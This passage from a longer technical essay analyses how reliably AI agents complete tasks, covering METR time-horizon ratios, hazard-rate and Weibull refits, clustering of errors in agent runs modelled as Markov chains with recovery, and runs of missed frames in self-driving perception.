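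Converting λ into an error rate per action requires knowing how many actions the agent takes for each minute of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, but it does not give exact times. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes has a λ of 0.0024 per human minute. If it takes two actions per human minute, its rate of fatal errors is 0.0012 per action. If it takes one action every five human minutes, the rate is 0.012. Both rates exclude errors the agent recovers from, such as mistyping a command and correcting it after reading the error message.

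### The predicted ratio and METR's figures

Ord had one pair of horizons to compare with his prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He considered this close enough to 0.322, given the noise in the data. Later models have fitted less well:

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
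| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

The figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as reported by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The 50 percent figure for Opus 4.5 comes from METR's January note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026), and the reported 80 percent figure for that model is 27 minutes. The 80 percent figure for Opus 4.6 follows from the adjustments in METR's March note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

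By this measure, Opus 4.5 handled tasks twice as long as GPT-5 did at 50 percent reliability, but was hardly better at 80 percent. If the hazard were constant, Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon would have been 93 minutes.

METR updated its task suite in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new measurements. The suite now includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. If that means a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, the 80 percent horizon would be 13 hours under a constant hazard. It would be between 4 and 7 hours if the ratio of the 80 percent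 horizon to the 50 percent horizon were the same as for the models since GPT-5.

### Refits with a falling hazard

If the hazard fell as the task went on, we would expect a ratio below 0.322. The usual model for this is the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(λt)^k). The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls over time when k is below 1. The predicted ratio becomes 0.322^(1/k).

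Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard. Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that a better fit alone would not have convinced him, because a statistical model with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was convinced because the extra parameter, k, was significantly below 1 for every AI model. The values for AI models clustered around 0.6 and changed little over the years, while humans had a k of about 0.37. Better AI models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but the shape of the hazard curve stayed much the same.

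With k = 0.6, the predicted ratio is 0.15, which is closer to the recent figures but still too high for Opus 4.5, whose ratio of 0.09 would require a k of about 0.48. Because of this low ratio, Ord had expected the model to have an unusually low k. Its estimated k turned out to be similar to those of other models, and he wrote that he was "pretty puzzled".

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence from outside METR's data. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and on 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, the second rate should be about the square of the first, or 21 percent. In March the two rates were 23 and 13 percent, and under a constant hazard the second should have been about 5 percent. Both pairs correspond to a k between 0.4 and 0.5.

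This comparison is useful because it does not depend on METR's tasks or curve. But the success rates and task lengths are OpenAI's own estimates, and the two groups may contain different kinds of work. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code for inference and serving systems. If the group of longer tasks contains more monitoring, its success rate will be misleadingly high.

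### How METR's curve produces the ratio

Ord's puzzle about Opus 4.5 has a likely explanation in how METR calculates horizons. METR does not find the 80 percent horizon by looking for the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. It fits a logistic curve to all the model's results and reads both horizons off the curve. As the March note sets out, the success rate on a task of length t is

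1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β). The ratio of the two horizons is therefore (1/4)^(1/β), and depends on nothing but the slope. A ratio of 0.322 requires a slope of 1.22, and the ratio for Opus 4.5 corresponds to a slope of 0.58.

So the ratio does not compare two separate measurements, and anything that flattens the curve lowers the ratio, including getting better at long tasks. METR points out in its January note that improving on tasks at the 20 percent horizon can lower the 80 percent horizon, even if the model is no worse at anything. The note calls the 80 percent horizon "kind of an afterthought".

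Failures on very short tasks flatten the curve even more. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but models sometimes fail them. A failure that the curve gave a 1 in 1,000 chance lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds, so the fitted curve flattens to make such failures less improbable. METR showed this effect by changing every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changes only improved the model's results. The ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon rose from 0.10 to about 0.23.

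METR also found a mistake in its curve fitting. Until 3 March 2026, METR's procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. This lowered all the 80 percent horizons and raised the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models. In the table of models, only the ratio for Opus 4.6 comes from the corrected procedure.

Task lengths are another source of error. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of long tasks depend heavily on estimates. When METR (2026) announced the version of the suite used for Opus 4.6, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Random errors in length make the curve flatter. If the hazard were constant and every task length had an error of the size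 METR finds in researchers' estimates, the measured ratio would be about 0.24, which would account for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio but not those of the later models.

The March note tries several other curves on Opus 4.6 and estimates what each would give if the task lengths were exact. These ratios follow from the horizons it reports:

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | Ratio as fitted | Ratio after adjusting for noisy task lengths |
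|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Logistic, with success capped at 99.5 percent | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Logistic, with one slope for all models | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Weibull | 0.10 | 0.18 |

METR stresses that the noise adjustment is very uncertain because it adds noise to the data and then extrapolates backwards. But the four curves agree much better after the adjustment.

METR tested each method by leaving out a family of tasks and predicting the results, and the curve with one slope for all models predicted best. This suggests that giving each model its own slope added more noise than information. If so, the fall in the ratio from 0.25 to 0.09 may mean very little, and a single ratio of about 0.19 for every model is the better estimate. An earlier METR analysis, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length,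 which implies a similar ratio of 0.20. *How to game the METR plot* also reproduces METR's headline trend from each model's overall accuracy and one fixed slope.

### What the ratio can show

A ratio near 0.2 is still well below 0.322, but METR's data alone do not quite rule out a constant hazard. Across recent models, METR found that reasonable alternative curves can lower the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raise the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. A curve that did both for Opus 4.6 would bring its ratio to about 0.3. Not everyone has accepted METR's range. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian refit, claims in its title that the 80 percent horizons are an order of magnitude off. On balance, the estimates of k and OpenAI's figures make it likely that success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts.

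This describes a collection of tasks and, as Zhao objected, does not show that the risk of failure falls while an agent works on a single task. The k of 0.53 from his simulation corresponds to a ratio of 0.12, so real agents' ratios are about as low as mixed difficulty alone would produce.

METR's repeated runs show that tasks of the same length are not equally hard. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50 percent horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks shared one constant hazard, each of these runs would be close to a coin flip. With METR's usual six runs per task, GPT-5 would then succeed every time on only a few percent of the tasks and fail every time on another few percent.

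Even a model without any hazard can explain the data. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats the length of a task as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's Elo rating, and the agent as an opponent with its own rating. The chance of success depends on the gap between the two. This gives a logistic curve like METR's and, according to the post, fits the data about as well as Ord's model. On this view, longer tasks are harder because they demand more skill, and the ratio can't be used to tell when in a task the agent fails.

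### Short tasks and high reliability

The shape of the curve matters when deploying an agent, even if its cause is unknown. METR notes that a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, and much of an agent's work consists of separate short jobs. Suppose an agent with the horizons reported for Opus 4.5 does a series of unrelated 27-minute tasks, and even one failure is unacceptable. Its reliability on each task is 80 percent, so the first failure comes on the fifth task on average. Under a constant hazard with a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, reliability would be 94 percent and the first failure would come on the sixteenth task on average. Relying on the half-life would therefore overestimate the mean time to failure by a factor of three. With the ratio of 0.19 from the single-slope curve, reliability would be 88 percent and the first failure would come on the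 eighth or ninth task on average.

The 50 percent horizon is itself too uncertain for precise forecasts. METR's 95 percent interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she does not take the central figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally. The horizons also come from tasks that a program can score. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

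The uncertainty is greatest at the reliability levels that a ban on fatal errors requires. With a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes, a constant hazard gives a 99 percent horizon of 4.2 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives 15 seconds. Ord reports that the 99 percent horizons from Weibull and logistic curves can differ by a factor of 20, although both curves fit the data about equally well. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. In its January note, METR estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1 percent of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2 percent were broken, a perfect agent would score 98 percent, and its 99 percent horizon would be measured as zero.

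## Tool-using agents whose errors make further errors likelier

The waits calculated for the 2 percent limit assume that an agent's errors are independent. They may not be, because a language-model agent chooses each action after reading a record of its earlier ones, and a mistake in the record can mislead it or set a bad example. Any changes the mistake made to files, accounts or databases also remain when the agent takes its next action.

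Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that errors follow other errors far more often than they would if errors were independent. It is harder to show that the first error causes the second, because a difficult task could cause both.

### Wrong answers planted in the history

The cleanest evidence comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, in which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task was designed to need no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

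The error rate per turn also rose as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the rise did not come from old mistakes making every later total wrong. The two remaining possible causes were the growing length of the conversation and the mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of a long history from the effect of earlier errors, researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, chose how many would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was fully correct, so length accounts for some of the decline. It fell further when a history of the same length contained more wrong answers. Task difficulty cannot explain this further drop, because the researchers decided which histories contained errors.

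The effect also occurred in larger models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean history but got worse as the number of planted errors rose. It did not occur in thinking models, which reason at length before they answer. The Qwen3 thinking models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to the old answers. Deleting old turns from the context helped non-thinking models. Asking models to recheck the previous total gave mixed results, since the checks used up context and contained mistakes of their own.

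The strongest agents now run on thinking models, so imitation of past errors may matter less than it did in 2025. But an agent's mistake can also delete a file or rename an account, and thinking afresh on the next turn does not reverse the change. The experiment excluded such damage by scoring each turn against the previous total. It also varied the share of errors across a whole history, so it does not measure how likely an error is right after a single error.

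Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in realistic tasks by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20 percent of the failures in GAIA, 33 percent in WebShop and 48 percent in ALFWorld resembled it. These figures are weak evidence because they come only from failed runs and because, as the researchers warn, the correctness of a step is subjective in such tasks.

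### Errors in real agent runs

The conditional error rates for real agents come from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers 2,518 runs, nearly all in software engineering or a computer terminal, and labels each step. A step counts as wrong if the agent committed to a decision that changed something, went against the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution.

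In software engineering, agents got 3.0 percent of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4 percent wrong after a wrong step. In the terminal, which the paper calls computer use, the rates were 5.3 and 58.1 percent.

These errors were not assigned at random, and the rates pool easy runs with hard ones, which could by itself make errors more frequent after other errors. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 12 percent of all steps belong to hopeless runs, in which the agent gets each step wrong with a probability of 40.4 percent, independently of the others. The remaining runs contain no errors. A wrong step can occur only in a hopeless run, so the step after it is wrong 40.4 percent of the time. A correct step probably belongs to an error-free run, and the step after it is wrong only 3.0 percent of the time. These rates equal the software figures, although no error in the example affects another.

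Real runs are surely less extreme than that, but pooled rates can't show by how much. The same problem affects an older figure that Wang and colleagues cite for SWE-agent, a coding agent. Its edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit, perhaps partly because some files are harder to edit. Wang and colleagues also cite research on predicting agent failures, in which nearly all the comparisons behind the published accuracy were between runs of different tasks. Among runs of the same task, predictions made early in a run were close to chance.

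A comparison within runs avoids much of this problem. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used data from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Lee selected the 515 combinations of model and task in which some attempts succeeded and others failed. For each combination, he listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs on that task, excluding runs by models from the same family, and counted a call to any other tool as off the path. Across 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, an off-path call raised the estimated chance that the next call was also off the path by 22.7 percentage points (95 percent interval 20.2 to 25.2), from a baseline of 18.1 percent.

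This regression allows each run its own overall tendency to stray, so the hopeless runs in the example above would have given an estimate near zero. If anything, 22.7 points understates persistence, because regressions of this kind are biased downwards when runs are short. With about 23 pairs per run, as here, the bias is roughly five points.

But leaving the path is not the same as making an error. An agent that has good reason to use an unusual tool for five calls in a row still contributes to the 22.7 points. A hard stretch in the middle of a task can also push several calls off the path without one causing the next. Nobody randomized which calls left the path, so this figure, at least, does not support a causal claim, although Wang and colleagues say that the study does because it holds the model and the task fixed.

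Lee found that successful runs kept closer to the path than failed runs by the same model on the same task, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero halfway through and became clear only near the end. He interprets this as gradual drift that causes failure. The same pattern would also appear if runs failed for some other reason and so never reached the tools they would have used last.

It is well established that errors cluster. Sinha's experiment shows that, on a toy task, errors make further errors more likely in models that don't think. The same is probably true to some extent of current agents, if only because mistakes leave damage behind, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

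### The two-state chain

A two-state Markov chain is the simplest way to put clustering into the calculation. The state is the outcome of the last action, correct or wrong. Let *u* be the chance of an error after a correct action and *v* the chance of an error after an error. In the long run, the agent must enter the error state as often as it leaves it, so (1 − p)u = p(1 − v), and

u = p(1 − v)/(1 − p).

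The earlier example of clustered errors has p = 0.01 and v = 0.3, so u = 0.00707. The value of v is illustrative but reasonable. In a two-state chain, the correlation between one outcome and the next is v − u, which is 0.29 here. The corresponding values are 0.23 for off-path calls in Lee's data and 0.37 and 0.53 in the data of Rahman and colleagues.

Starting from a correct action, the first error takes T₁ = 1/u actions on average, or 141. As with independent errors, one more action shows whether a second follows, so the mean wait for two in a row is

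T₂ = (T₁ + 1)/v.

By the same argument, the mean wait for three errors in a row is T₃ = (T₂ + 1)/v, and so on for longer streaks.

For two errors within k actions, the control-loop formula needs only small changes. After an error, the agent avoids another one in the same window if the next action is correct, with probability 1 − v, and so are the k − 2 actions after it. The chance of a gap short enough to break the rule is therefore

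s = 1 − (1 − v)(1 − u)^(k−2),

and the mean wait is 1/u + 1/(ps). The table compares the chain with independent errors at the same average rate of 1 percent.

| What breaks the rule | Mean wait, independent errors | Mean wait, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| One error | 100 | 141 |
| Two in a row | 10,100 | 475 |
| Three in a row | 1,010,100 | 1,590 |
| Two within 4 actions | 3,467 | 464 |
| Two within 50 actions | 357 | 341 |
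| Two within 100 actions | 259 | 295 |

A thousand actions contain ten errors on average in both columns. With clustering, these errors fall into about seven bursts, so the agent goes longer before its first error. But after an error, the next action has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, instead of 1 percent. Each additional consecutive error that the rule tolerates therefore multiplies the wait before failure by only a little over three, compared with about a hundred when errors are independent. Most of the protection that a tolerant rule seems to offer depends on the assumption that errors are independent.

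Clustering therefore helps under a rule that forbids any error and hurts under a rule that forbids several close together. The last two rows show that the second effect reverses when the window is long enough. In a window of 100 actions the agent makes one error on average, so a second is not unusual, and clustering helps by confining the errors to fewer windows. With these numbers, clustering switches from hurting to helping at a window of 58 actions. It hurts under a window rule only if violations would be rare with independent errors, as the designer normally intends.

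If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 0.001 per action, an agent takes an average of 21,900 actions to reach the limit of two unsafe actions within 50 steps, or 110 hours at 200 actions an hour. If the action after an unsafe one is also unsafe 30 percent of the time, the average falls to about 4,520 actions, or 23 hours.

Stronger clustering can make violations rarer. At a fixed average error rate of 1 percent, two errors in a row come soonest when v is 0.5, after 398 actions. When v is 0.98, they take about 5,050 actions because bursts rarely begin, but the average burst then lasts 50 actions. Under a rule that counts each burst as one violation, the agent that spent 81 turns waiting for Alex Turner would have committed only one, so an operator who only counted violations would miss how bad it was.

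Putting the measured rates into the chain gives much shorter waits than the 1 percent example:

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 4.8 percent | 11.2 percent |
| First error | 33 steps | 19 steps |
| Two in a row | 85 steps | 34 steps |
| Two in a row, if independent | 456 steps | 88 steps |
| Three in a row | 213 steps | 61 steps |
| Three in a row, if independent | 9,540 steps | 795 steps |

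These figures assume that the agent keeps working and that the chance of an error at each step depends only on the step before. The runs averaged only 28 steps in software and 33 in the terminal, so the longer waits would span several runs.

Whether errors cause each other makes little difference when predicting how often violations occur. In the example with hopeless runs, two wrong steps in a row occur about every 73 steps, close to the 85 from the chain and far from the 456 under independence. The cause does matter for fixing the problem. Clearing the agent's context helps if old errors are producing new ones, but if the task is too hard for the agent, it will make the same errors after a fresh start.

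### Why a worst-case rate does not help

The formulas for independent errors still give a valid lower bound on the wait if p is at least as high as the error rate after any possible history, as in the control loop. For the clustered agent, p must be at least 0.3. The formula for two errors in a row then guarantees a mean wait of at least 14 actions, while the actual mean is 475. In computer use, where the error rate after an error is 58.1 percent, the guaranteed mean is less than five steps. For an agent as confused as the one waiting for Alex Turner, p is close to 1, and the guaranteed mean is barely above two actions, the minimum for two errors in a row.

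Even this poor bound may be impossible to prove. Engineers can estimate the worst electromagnetic interference a car will encounter, but there is no comparable way to find the worst history for an agent, because that history is a long text that includes web pages, error messages and other people's instructions.

Separate upper bounds on the error rate after a correct action and after an error would help. Suppose the rate never exceeds 0.00707 after a correct action, whatever came before, and never exceeds 0.3 after an error. By the same comparison as for the control loop, the agent then breaks the rule no sooner than a two-state chain with exactly these rates, so its mean wait for two errors in a row is at least 475 actions.

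What happened before the latest action matters, because an agent can act correctly while an earlier mistake is still in its files or its plan. Rahman and colleagues found that the last step was labelled correct in 84.1 percent of failed software and computer-use runs. The outcome of the latest action is therefore a poor guide to whether the run is going well, and a better model needs a state for unrepaired damage.

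### Recovery from a contaminated state

Wang and colleagues describe such a model with three states. In a *clean* run, nothing is wrong. In a *contaminated* run, an earlier mistake still affects it, even if the latest action was correct. A *failed* run cannot recover. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

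Let Tc and Tx be the mean number of steps to failure from the clean and the contaminated state. They satisfy

Tc = 1 + (1 − q)Tc + qTx

Tx = 1 + rTc + (1 − r − b)Tx.

The first equation gives Tc = Tx + 1/q. Putting this into the second gives Tx = 1/b + r/(qb), and so

Tc = 1/q + 1/b + r/(qb).

In Wang and colleagues' example, a clean run has a 3 percent chance of becoming contaminated at each step (q = 0.03), and a contaminated run has a 5 percent chance of failing at each step (b = 0.05). Without recovery, the mean time to failure is 33 + 20 = 53 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25 percent chance of recovering at each step (r = 0.25), the mean rises to 220 steps. The run is then five times as likely to recover as to fail, so it takes six contaminations on average to produce a failure, and each round from a clean state to recovery or failure lasts about 37 steps on average. The chance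 of getting through 100 steps without failing rises from 11 to 64 percent.

The hazard in this model starts at zero, because a clean run cannot fail in one step. With r = 0.25, it levels off within about ten steps, at 0.46 percent per step. The errors behind the failures are not independent, since a mistake raises the chance of failure at the next step from zero to 5 percent. Someone who looked only at when runs failed might conclude that they were independent, because the hazard would look almost constant.

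When the model starts from a survival of 220 steps, preventing mistakes and limiting their damage each help at least as much as recovering from them. Doubling r gives 387 steps, halving b gives 407, and halving q gives 420. The formula therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that long-run survival depends mainly on r. Recovery looks decisive in the paper's comparison because r starts from zero there.

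Another way to write the formula makes it easier to use with data. If ρ = r/(r + b) is the share of contaminations that end in recovery, the mean time to failure is

1/(q(1 − ρ)) + 1/b.

Rahman and colleagues provide a rough estimate of ρ. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5 percent of runs overall, 72 percent in software and 19 percent in computer use. With the same illustrative q and b, these rates give means of 68, 139 and 61 steps, respectively. The estimate is rough because a run can recover from its first mistake and fail because of a second, or end before the first causes damage.

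Software agents overlooked their mistake in 76 percent of cases, but failing tests and error messages then revealed it. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but still couldn't fix it, so the difference between the two kinds of work does not come from how well agents notice their own mistakes. Rahman and colleagues attribute the computer-use agents' difficulty to poorer feedback from the environment, which is plausible, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

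Wang and colleagues found much poorer recovery in their own data, which cover 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The first fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven of them. Agents responded to some deviation in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the damage. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief that had led to the error, so the same loop returned in another form.

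The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show that r is close to zero. A run in which an agent noticed and repaired its mistake would probably have succeeded and been left out. For the same reason, the 95 runs can't show how much an error raises the chance of another. A language model also did all the labelling, and the paper doesn't check its labels against those of human annotators.

The runs are more informative about what recovery would require. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Lee is more hopeful about restarts, estimating that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9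 to 53.7 percent. But he has not tried this, and the estimate assumes that restarted runs would keep to the path as well as successful runs do.

### Whether clustering explains failure on long tasks

A common intuition is that if errors make further errors likelier, long tasks must fail more often than independent errors would predict. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue this in *Beyond pass@1*, based on 23,392 runs of ten open-weight models. In their standard set-up, average success fell from 76.3 percent on tasks that take a human up to five minutes to 52.1 percent on tasks that take two hours or more. They call the decline "super-linear", meaning faster than the (1 − p)^N expected from independent errors, and attribute it to positive correlation between errors.

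If a single error fails the task, as (1 − p)^N assumes, this explanation cannot be right. Over N steps with an average error rate of p, the expected number of errors is pN. Every failed run has at least one error, so the chance of failure is at most pN, however the errors depend on one another. Correlation therefore cannot make failure grow faster than in proportion to the length of the task, let alone exponentially.

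Independent errors already come fairly close to this limit. When pN = 1, they give at least a 63 percent chance of failure, and no form of dependence can raise the chance of failure by more than a factor of 1.58 at any run length. Reaching the limit would require that no run contain more than one error, but clustering puts more errors in the same run and so leaves more runs without any. Over 69 actions at p = 0.01, the limit is 69 percent, independent errors cause failure half the time, and the clustered agent with v = 0.3 fails only 39 percent of the time.

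The data do not show a generally faster decline either. To get a prediction for long tasks, which take a human 30 minutes to two hours, Khanal and colleagues treat them as about four times as long as short ones and raise the short-task success rate to the fourth power. They report the result for Qwen3 30B, which did worse than predicted. The same calculation for all ten models gives a different impression:

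| Model | Short tasks, percent | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9 | 77.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 74.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 33.0 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 31.1 | 37.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7 | 29.5 | 62.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5 | 8.2 | 12.1 |
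| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Eight of the ten did better than predicted, though some by less than the margin of error. Six of the ten did worse than predicted on medium tasks, which were treated as twice as long as short ones. The pattern is weak, and the length multiples of two and four are guesses. According to the paper, document tasks that take a human 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25.

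When success does fall faster than predicted, the most likely reason is that longer tasks have harder steps, which raise the average error rate. Khanal and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 Air ended 1 percent of its short runs before completing the first subtask, but 25 percent of its very long ones. They take this as evidence of correlated errors. The result fits better with harder tasks, because a run that fails at the first subtask has had little time for one error to lead to another.

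Correlated errors can still make long tasks fail more often if a task fails only when several errors occur close together. The test software used by Khanal and colleagues, for example, stopped any run in which the agent made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps. This rule soon stops an agent that keeps repeating one mistake, but never one that makes just as many different mistakes far apart.

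## Vehicle perception that fails for several frames in a row

A self-driving car finds other road users with a *detector*, a learned model that searches each frame from a camera or lidar (a laser scanner) for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. It often processes ten or more frames a second. Here each frame counts as one action, and an error is a frame in which the detector misses an object. An agent's earlier mistakes can mislead it, but a typical detector processes each frame separately, so one miss does not cause the next. Misses still come in runs, because whatever made the object hard to see is usually there in the next frame too.

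Short runs of missed frames do little harm because a *tracker*, a program that follows each object from frame to frame, keeps a recently seen object in the car's model of the road and predicts where it has moved. These predictions drift without new measurements, so the tracker has to stop predicting at some point. The tracker in *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, fills in at most two missed frames in a row.

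### The longest run a car can survive

Suppose a car is travelling at v metres per second towards an obstacle x metres away, and its brakes can slow it by b metres per second every second. Stopping takes v²/(2b) metres. If the car keeps its speed while it can't see the obstacle, it can stay blind for at most

(x − v²/(2b))/v

seconds. Multiplying by the frame rate gives the number of frames. With b = 2.86, an obstacle 60 metres away and ten frames a second, a car at 40 km/h can go 34 frames without seeing the obstacle. At 60 km/h it can go only six, mainly because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

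*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calculates how long a car approaching a stopped one at 40 km/h can fail to detect it and still stop in time. The moving car uses a lidar detector at ten frames a second and normally starts to brake gently 34.7 metres away. In the worst case, it loses sight of the stopped car at 19.65 metres, when it has slowed to about 7.9 metres per second, and accelerates because the road ahead appears clear. After 0.48 seconds it is doing 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left, and an emergency stop takes 15.4 metres. If the detector misses the stopped car for any longer, the moving car can no longer stop before reaching it.

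At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is about five frames. The tracker in this example drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so the limit is 9 + 5 = 14 frames.

A faster detector would not automatically make the car safer. At 20 frames a second, the limit rises to 19 frames, but the tracker's nine frames cover only 0.45 seconds instead of 0.9, so the car can go without a detection for 0.95 seconds, compared with 1.4 before. *Albireo* therefore recommends treating the tracker's limit as a short period of time rather than a fixed number of frames.

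Detection gaps shorter than the limit still force the car to brake harder afterwards. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores missed detections by the peak deceleration they require, which a count of missed frames does not measure.

### One miss rate, very different risks

Scattered misses can also interrupt braking for too long, so Salay and colleagues use a window constraint. An approach to a stopped car lasts at most 55 frames, and they count the approach as a crash if the detector misses the car in 14 or more of those frames, consecutive or not. This rule is cautious, since the tracker would bridge many of the scattered misses.

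On KITTI, a public dataset of driving in and around Karlsruhe, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 percent of 1,479 frames from uncrowded scenes and 4.5 percent of 67 frames from crowded ones. Assuming misses are independent and adding a margin for sampling error, the paper estimates the chance of a hazardous approach at about 1 in 10,000. It also assumes a stopped car every 500 metres, which gives one hazardous approach every 5,000 km.

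Almost 90 percent of this calculated risk comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector did slightly better in them. There were only 67 crowded frames, so the margin of error is wide enough that the calculation has to use a miss rate of 11 percent for these scenes.

The independence assumption matters much more than the sample size. The table uses the measured rate of 5.2 percent, without a margin, and varies only how the misses are distributed and what counts as hazardous.

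| How misses occur | What counts as hazardous | Mean distance between hazardous approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 14 misses in a row | 12 quadrillion km |
| Independently | 14 misses in 55 frames | 830,000 km |
| In every frame, for 5.2 percent of stopped cars | Either | 10 km |

The last row is an extreme case, but Salay and colleagues accept a milder version of it. They consider it appropriate to treat misses as independent for typical cars, but expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to keep missing it. If the detector misses one stopped car in a thousand in every frame, the miss rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but a hazardous approach occurs at least once every 500 km on average, ten times as often as their bound allows.

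*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applies the same stopped-car scenario to a camera detector. It uses a miss rate of 23 percent and counts every miss as a crash, rather than requiring 14 misses. This gives a hazardous approach every 2.2 km. Salvi and colleagues call the assumption conservative, which is true if most misses are brief. If the detector keeps missing the same car for the whole approach, the figure is about right. The two studies used different detectors and datasets, so their results don't show which detector is safer.

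### Why a missed object stays missed

At 40 km/h and ten frames a second, a car moves only 1.1 metres between frames. The trained model stays the same, and the object, the light and anything blocking the view barely change. Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that a learned detector's errors should therefore be consistent for very similar inputs. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 148 missed pedestrians by type and found that small and partly hidden people remained a major problem. This is consistent with Motro and Ghosh's argument, since a person who looks small because they are far away will also look small in the next frame.

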